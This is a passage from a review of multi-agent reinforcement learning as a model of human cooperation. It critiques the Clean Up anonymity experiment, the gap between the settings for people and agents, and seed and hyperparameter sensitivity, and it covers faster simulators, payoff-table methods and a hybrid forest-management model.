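The territoriality score needs similar caution. It equals one divided by the average number of players who visited each part of the river, leaving out parts that nobody visited. A river that only one player entered would therefore get the highest possible score, even though nobody had divided it up. Among people, the drop in the score from 0.42 to 0.36 means this average rose from about 2.4 to 2.8 players. Among agents, it rose from about 1.7 to 2.4.

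Players who spend more time cleaning will probably overlap more, so the extra cleaning may explain the drop in territoriality. The scores still show that being identifiable didn't lead people or agents to divide the river into territories. This is useful because earlier agents in Clean Up, as McKee and colleagues note, had developed both spatial and temporal ways of sharing the work, depending on their intrinsic reward.

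### Different rivers

People and agents played under different settings:

| Setting | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an apple regrows per step, at best | 0.067 | 0.03 |
| Chance of new pollution per step | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Pollution level at which regrowth begins to slow | 30% | 0% |
| Pollution level at which regrowth stops | 60% | 32% |
| Steps per episode | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of giving a fine | 4 | 1 |
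| Cost of receiving a fine | 40 | 50 |

When 30% of the river is polluted, people's apples still grow at full speed, while the agents' apples grow at a sixteenth of their full speed. People could neglect the river for a while without slowing apple growth, whereas any pollution slowed it for the agents. This may be one reason the agents' earnings depended so much more on the condition.

Hughes and colleagues reply that they had to adapt the game to create a similar dilemma for people, who react more slowly than agents. They also checked that both versions are social dilemmas, relying on their 2018 work for the agent version. This is a fair reason to compare the direction of the effects, but it doesn't make their sizes comparable. Training another population of agents under the human settings would show how much of the difference comes from the river.

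### What anonymity changed

The agents were almost certain to clean less when anonymous. Self-interested agents usually fail to keep the river clean without the intrinsic reward, and the researchers modelled anonymity by corrupting the information that reward depends on, so cleaning no longer reliably protected an agent from the penalty. The turn-taking result tests the model harder, because the reward formula doesn't include the order in which agents clean.

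The researchers explain that the noise represents people's limited attention. Even when everyone else looks the same, a person can follow a nearby player for a short time but can't keep track of the whole group. Adding noise to the information instead of removing it also let them use the same neural network in both conditions. Both reasons are sensible, but unless someone measures how much people lose track of one another, the amount of noise is another number that modellers can adjust.

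For people, the identifiable condition changed several things at once. It let others see how much a participant had cleaned, which could create a concern for reputation. It also let the participant see how much the others had cleaned, which matters to anyone who cleans only if enough others do. Finally, it helped players tell who deserved a fine, which could take away 40 points.

Questionnaire responses give some support to the reputation account. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their concern about others tracking their cleaning at 4.0 on average when they were identifiable and 1.8 when they were anonymous. This doesn't rule out the other explanations, since people can worry about their reputation and also respond to what others do.

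An experiment could separate them by adding two conditions. In one, players would see how much everyone cleaned but not which bar belonged to whom. In the other, the rest of the group would see how much a player cleaned, but that player would not see how much the others cleaned. If the effect comes from reputation, only the second condition should increase cleaning.

### A norm that agents already know

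The model also assumes that everyone knows which behaviour earns a good reputation. Each agent receives a direct measure of cleaning, so it doesn't have to discover that the group values cleaning rather than, say, staying out of others' way. The human players also had help, because tutorials explained how pollution affects apples and the screen showed how much they had cleaned.

Hughes and colleagues list this as a limitation. Their model can explain how a concern for reputation might sustain cleaning, but not how cleaning became the way to earn a reputation.

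### The missing rivals

Hughes and colleagues believe that no other MARL model of cooperation in Clean Up predicts the effect of anonymity. Inequity-averse agents, for example, respond to how rewards are distributed and don't need to know who receives them. Hughes and colleagues argue that agents that copy how "nice" others have been don't need to identify them either, because these agents respond to whether others clean.

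This argument is weaker for agents that respond to others' cleaning. The anonymous condition hid the other players' cleaning levels as well as their identities, and someone picking apples often can't see the river. An agent that cleans only after seeing enough others clean would therefore probably clean less in the anonymous condition, even with no concern for reputation. The rule for conditional cooperators in the section on agent-based models works this way, but nobody has yet fitted such a rule to the Clean Up data.

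The experiment also did not test payoff-biased imitation. The screen showed participants their own earnings but not anyone else's, so they could judge others' success only by watching them pick apples. Within a group, players who cleaned less also collected more apples, so people who copied success would tend to clean less in both conditions.

The researchers don't claim that theirs is the only model that could fit, or that reputation necessarily explains why people cooperated. They think the experiment establishes that people cooperate in Clean Up when they can track one another's contributions and cooperate less when they are anonymous, and that any model should reproduce both facts. Researchers can then compare future models by how well they explain a growing list of such facts. This plan is reasonable, but so far only one model has been tested this way. The experiment shows that MARL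 can reproduce some features of human behaviour in a complex setting, but not that it does so better than a theory-driven model.

### Little sign of practice

The experiment offers little evidence that practice changed how well people did, although advocates of MARL value it partly because it represents individual practice. The researchers compared group earnings in the first and last episodes of each condition, separating groups by which condition they played first. Earnings did not change significantly in any of the four comparisons.

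Each comparison involved only 12 groups and two episodes, so it could easily have missed a small improvement. The participants may also have learned most of what they needed from the tutorials they completed before the first episode. Their turn-taking and territoriality scores did differ significantly between the first seven episodes and the last seven, so they may have organised the work differently as they gained experience.

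To test whether practice matters for people, researchers would need a harder game or much less training beforehand. They could then compare the order in which people and agents learn each skill, as well as how they behave once they can play.

### The effect of talk

Participants in Clean Up could not discuss a plan. Hertz and colleagues report that in other commons experiments, cooperation improves significantly when participants can communicate, even if nobody can enforce their promises. They cite experiments that Marco Janssen and others published in 2010.

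Standard game theory doesn't explain this, because self-interested people should ignore promises that aren't binding and that it pays to break. Hertz and colleagues list several possible explanations, none of which they consider conclusive: talk may help people coordinate, build trust or put pressure on one another. In their review, accepted in December 2024, they also state that no MARL model explains the effect.

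Other kinds of models partly explain how communication affects cooperation. In Song and colleagues' evolutionary model, a free signal of intent helps cooperation when players interact only with their neighbours, but the signal can't express a plan, a reason or a complaint. The agents in AgentEx negotiate a target for the stock, and trust affects whether they keep to the agreement. AgentEx accounts for differences between groups that could all talk, so it doesn't explain why groups that talk do better than silent ones.

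Marco Janssen and Jacopo Baggio made a more direct comparison by building agent-based models from several theories of behaviour and testing them against data from irrigation experiments, in which communication affected the results. No theory clearly outperformed the others, so a model's fit to a set of experiments does not establish that its theory is the right one. Testing several theories on the same data, which the Clean Up study did not do, helps to reveal this problem.

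The language-model agents in the GovSim fishery could hold a conversation, which helped them preserve the fish. But they learned to negotiate from human writing, so their success doesn't show which part of the conversation helped.

Hertz and colleagues cite evidence that how people talk, for instance whether they are constructive, seems to matter more than the specific content. If so, a model whose agents exchange only numbers or yes-or-no signals omits the more important part of communication. Researchers could test this by comparing human groups limited to numerical proposals with groups that can talk freely.

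## Cost, transparency and replication

Comparing several theories on the same data, as Marco Janssen and Jacopo Baggio did for irrigation, requires running every model many times. The computing time per run therefore limits which comparisons researchers can make.

The replicator equation requires almost no computation. For the public goods game, one line of algebra gives the time cooperation takes to fall from 90% to 10%, and an ordinary computer can solve the equation for thousands of other settings in seconds. A theory-driven model has to be simulated, but its agents usually need no training.

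The Clean Up study required far more computation. For each condition, Hughes and colleagues trained 120 agents, each with its own network and its own process for updating it. The agents played in 2,000 parallel worlds, with five agents chosen at random for each episode. Each agent took 100 million steps, so each condition required 2.4 million episodes, or 2.4 billion steps of the game.

### Faster simulators

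New simulators have sharply cut this computing time by running thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor (GPU). SocialJax does this with JAX, a programming library. Guo and colleagues measured its speed with agents that acted at random. One copy of the older Clean Up program ran 2,700 steps per second. One copy in SocialJax was slower, at 1,100, but 4,096 copies together ran 610,000. At these rates, 2.4 billion steps would take ten days with one copy of the older program and 66 minutes with SocialJax, not counting the time agents need to choose actions and learn. This is only a rough guide to the computing time for the 2025 study, because the SocialJax version has seven players and a different map.

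Guo and colleagues estimate that SocialJax is 50 to 140 times faster than the older system for Clean Up when learning is included. They calculated the older system's training time from its speed instead of running the training to the end. SocialJax agents also receive a grid of numbers instead of an image, so they have less to process.

Simulators for other tasks show similar speedups. *Assistax* (2025), which simulates robots that assist people, completes a training run of 40 million steps in about 20 minutes, compared with 8.3 hours for an older system. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the effect of better code from that of better hardware. Its simulator of a strategy game ran 78 times faster than the previous one on the same CPU, and about 4,900 times faster on a GPU.

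The experiments in *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a set of competitive games, still took 101.6 GPU-hours on two consumer graphics cards, or about two days if both ran constantly. A university group can afford two such cards, so computing cost is now a much weaker objection to MARL than it was when researchers needed a large cluster. The best use of cheaper computing is to repeat experiments with different settings.

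### Settings that can change the answer

A MARL modeller has to choose many settings, and only some of them describe anything about people:

| Setting | Behavioural meaning |
|---|---|
| Discount factor | How much a person cares about the future |
| Learning rate | In simple Q-learning, how quickly new experience replaces old. In a deep network, none that anyone could measure in a person |
| Exploration | Willingness to try something else, although the schedule for reducing it is usually a technical choice |
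| Network design | Loosely, how much an agent can perceive and remember |
| Optimiser and batch size, which govern how the network updates | None |
| Reward scale | None in itself, but it can act like a change in exploration |
| Random seed | None in itself. It determines the chance events in a run |

A random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. Runs that differ only in their seed can end differently, because early random choices affect what agents experience and therefore learn. Suppose cooperation fails in one run out of five on average. A study with five seeds would contain no failed runs about 33% of the time, and a study with 30 seeds about 0.1% of the time.

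Studies of deep learners often use few seeds. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), which includes a version of Clean Up, chose its settings with three seeds and reported results from five new ones. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026), which simulates much simpler learners, used up to 1,000 seeds per condition and extended some runs to 200 million rounds to check whether the outcome changed.

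The number of seeds matters more in some games than in others. Guo and colleagues trained agents to value another agent's reward three quarters as much as their own. The average return was 1,310 in Clean Up, with a standard deviation of 410, and 163 in Coins, a simpler two-player game, with a standard deviation close to zero.

In the 2025 Clean Up study, the agents in each condition's 24 groups had all learned in the same population, so the groups are not independent training runs. A chance event early in training could have affected every group. The very small p-values show that the two trained populations behaved differently, but not how often newly trained populations would differ in the same way.

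*Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) varied the learning rate and discount factor of Q-learners from 0.1 to 0.9. The Q-learners again generally cooperated more when they learned more slowly and gave more weight to future rewards. Researchers could try to estimate both parameters from people's choices, but they could not do this for the Clean Up study's learning rate of 0.000321, which controls how far a network's weights move in each update.

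Exploration can help or harm cooperation. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), agents that explored too little did not reach a cooperative solution even when trained twice as long, while too much exploration made the final outcome less cooperative. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in harder dilemmas, cooperation emerged when the incentive to explore declined during training, but not when it stayed constant.

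Weng and Lee (2026) measured the effect in more detail in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours and all used the same deep Q-network. After training, they stopped the learning and tested every population with the same low level of exploration. Populations that had explored more during training cooperated less in the test, on average over 30 seeds. Their networks had come to assign almost equal values to cooperating and defecting. Random actions during the test can't explain the difference, because every population had the same amount of randomness.

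Weng and Lee attribute the failure largely to the shared network, which has to combine conflicting experience from all 900 agents. When they divided the agents into ten groups with separate networks, high exploration reduced cooperation less. But these groups cooperated far less to begin with, so Weng and Lee set the threshold for a collapse of cooperation at 15%, compared with 55% for the single network.

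Cooperation also held up better when the network received two extra inputs, the current level of exploration and how far training had progressed. People who share a fishery may know how experienced their neighbours are, but they have no equivalent measure of training progress. A setting or input can therefore determine whether a model produces cooperation even when it corresponds to nothing in the system being modelled.

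The scale of rewards can have a similar effect. The Q-learner that cooperated about 12% of the time in the public goods game would cooperate about 2% of the time if the modeller doubled every payoff, even though doubling only changes the units. In Clean Up, halving the value of an apple doubles the weight of reputation relative to apples. Hughes and colleagues write in one place that each apple earns one point and in another that two apples earn one point, so anyone repeating the study needs to know which is right.

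Modellers can also introduce bias when they choose the settings. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) tried 100 random combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest average joint reward. In a social dilemma, joint reward is high when agents cooperate, so this procedure favours settings that produce cooperation, the behaviour being studied. This is sensible for engineering cooperative machines, but for modelling people it would be better to take the settings from behavioural evidence or report how often cooperation appears across the whole range of settings.

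### Explaining and repeating a result

When an equation predicts that cooperation will collapse, a reader can find the term responsible. In a theory-driven model, a modeller can remove a rule and rerun the simulation to see its effect. By contrast, the memory component of each Clean Up agent's network alone has about 100,000 weights, and no single weight stands for a motive or a plan. Researchers can still learn why the agents behave as they do, but each explanation requires its own experiment, such as changing the rewards, testing agents in controlled situations, or examining the network as Weng and Lee did.

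Repeating a result also depends on what researchers publish. Barfuss provides notebooks, code and a list of required software for every result that the 2025 article derives from the learning equations. Agent-based modellers have a standard format for describing their models. In MARL, Guo and colleagues could not compare SocialJax directly with the published results of Melting Pot, an influential collection of social dilemma games, because the code for Melting Pot's original learning algorithms is not public. They published their own code and settings, so others can at least repeat the SocialJax experiments.

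### How many agents

The replicator equation describes an infinitely large population. Simulations with simple rules often include thousands of agents, such as the 10,000 farms in the Bali grid model. Studies in which every agent has its own deep network usually have a few agents in each game. The Clean Up study trained 120 agents, but only five played together at a time.

Learning is a bigger obstacle to larger groups than simulator speed. SocialJax ran its harvesting games almost as fast with 20 agents as with seven, but the number of possible combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has eight actions, five agents have 32,768 combinations and 20 agents have more than a billion billion. Independent learners don't have to list these combinations, but they still have to cope with the variety of situations that result.

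Barfuss and colleagues describe several ways to manage this. Agents can share a network, as Weng and Lee's did in populations of up to 2,500. Researchers can also start with a small group and add agents gradually. In mean-field methods, each agent responds to the average behaviour of the others instead of to each individual. These shortcuts remove details that may matter. For example, an agent that receives only an average could not follow the Alanya rotation, because the average does not show whose turn it is at each site.

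Assuming an infinite population can also change the result. Imitators in a single group of five can copy defectors in a game where a large population would learn to cooperate. Fifteen fishers worked the fishing ground at Alanya before the conflict there, so a simulation with five learners may be closer to that fishery than an equation for an infinite population.

### Different goals, different standards

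Barfuss and colleagues compare MARL with complex systems science, a field that includes evolutionary game theory and studies how large-scale patterns arise from simple interactions. The main differences are:

| | Complex systems science | MARL |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Understand cooperation, then improve it | Improve cooperation, then understand it |
| Environment | Few variables | Many variables |
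| Cooperative behaviour | Available from the start | Agents have to learn it |
| Usual standards of success | Level of cooperation, and a plausible, simple mechanism | Total welfare, and an algorithm that scales up and works in new situations |
| Methods | Mathematical analysis of change over time | Algorithm design and simulation |
| Main advantages | Results that mathematics can explain, at low computing cost | Varied agents and large environments |

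These goals explain some habits that cause problems when researchers use MARL to study people. Someone who wants to improve cooperation has good reason to tune an algorithm until agents cooperate, and doesn't need to check whether its settings resemble human psychology.

Neither set of standards in the comparison includes matching human behaviour, although Barfuss and colleagues recommend testing predictions against experiments and field observations. The Clean Up study therefore fits neither column well, because it used MARL methods to explain what people did. The comparison has no column for theory-driven agent-based models, so it doesn't show how they rank against MARL.

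### From trained policies to a payoff table

Barfuss and colleagues argue for combining the two fields. One method they mention is empirical game-theoretic analysis, which reduces a complex simulation to a payoff table. It usually works like this:

1. Researchers collect a set of policies, for instance by training agents with different rewards.
2. They stop the agents from learning, so each policy stays fixed.
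3. They simulate every mix of these policies many times and record what each policy earns on average.
4. They enter the averages in a payoff table.
5. They look for mixes in which nobody would gain by switching policy, or use the replicator equation to predict which policies would spread.
6. They can then train a new agent against the predicted mix. If it earns more than the existing policies, they add its policy to the set and repeat the analysis.

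Guo and colleagues carried out the first part of this process to draw Schelling diagrams. They trained cooperators with a shared reward and defectors with individual rewards, then mixed the two types and averaged their rewards over 30 episodes. In Clean Up, apples grew only if at least three of the seven agents were cooperators.

As an invented example of the later steps, suppose simulations of a game with three players give these averages:

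| Other players who clean | Cleaning policy earns | Eating policy earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 80 |

If a fraction $x$ of a large population uses the cleaning policy and groups form at random, the average advantage of cleaning is

$$10(1-x)^2 - 10 \cdot 2x(1-x) - 30x^2 = 10 - 40x$$

The replicator equation therefore predicts that the population will settle at 25% cleaners, with everyone earning about 24 on average. If everyone cleaned, each would earn 50. Once the simulation has provided the payoffs, we can calculate where imitation would lead without any further training.

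The number of possible policy mixes limits the method. Five players can form six mixes with two policies and 2,002 with ten. Twenty players with ten policies can form about 10 million.

The table also leaves out most of what made the simulation worth running, including when players cleaned and how polluted the river was. Barfuss and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a few important states of a large environment instead of none. García and Traulsen's objection to hand-picked strategies still applies even if agents learned the policies, because the result depends on which ones researchers collected. Using the replicator equation also assumes that people can copy a whole trained policy, including the skill to carry it out.

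### Equations as a guide to large simulations

Researchers can also solve a small model before they run a large one. They reduce the environment to a few states, write learning equations for it, and solve these equations for many settings and starting points to find where the outcome changes. Geng and colleagues, for example, mapped how many stable outcomes their two-state game has for each combination of discount factor and exploration.

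Such a map shows where a large simulation needs the most care. For the two-state commons, a modeller could run a few simulations with discount factors well outside the range of about 0.7 to 0.85 and many more inside it. Runs near a threshold also need to be longer, because learning slows there.

The main risk is that the threshold changes when the modeller adds what the equations leave out, such as a map, skills to learn, or the chance variation that can help learners escape defection. The large simulation is therefore still needed to test the prediction.

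### A learning governor among rule-based users

A modeller can also use different methods for different agents. *Learning from conceptual models* (Harati-Asl, Perez and Molowny-Horas, 2024) simulates an outbreak of mountain pine beetle in a forest in British Columbia. In the model, a government wants logging companies to cut trees around new infestations to stop the beetles spreading. It cannot pay or force the companies to do this, but it can label those that help as "responsible users".

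The companies follow written rules. Each company multiplies a score for how well established the label is by a score for how distinctive it would be, and helps if the result is high enough to justify the cost. The government uses reinforcement learning to learn when to ask for the costly work. When it doesn't ask, it gives every company the label, which makes the label better known but less distinctive.

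Harati-Asl and colleagues compared this learning government with one that decided at random, running each version 50 times. They also simulated a forest where no company helped and one where every company did. At first, learning made no difference. The beetles spread before the label had gained any value, so almost no company cooperated under either government. When the government and companies interacted for 20 steps before the outbreak, the learning government saved more healthy forest than the random one, and about as much as full cooperation did.

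With only ten steps of preparation, the random government ended with slightly less healthy forest than if nobody had acted, because cooperation began after the beetles had spread and companies then cut large areas around them.

The hybrid takes less computation and is easier to understand than a simulation in which every company learns. Only one agent learns, it makes a single yes-or-no decision, and the written rules show why companies refuse. The planner that Oin and colleagues trained to divide resources among imitators has a similar structure. But in both models, the learner adapts to agents whose decision rules never change. Real companies might find a way to earn the label without doing the work, which a government trained on fixed rules would not have encountered.
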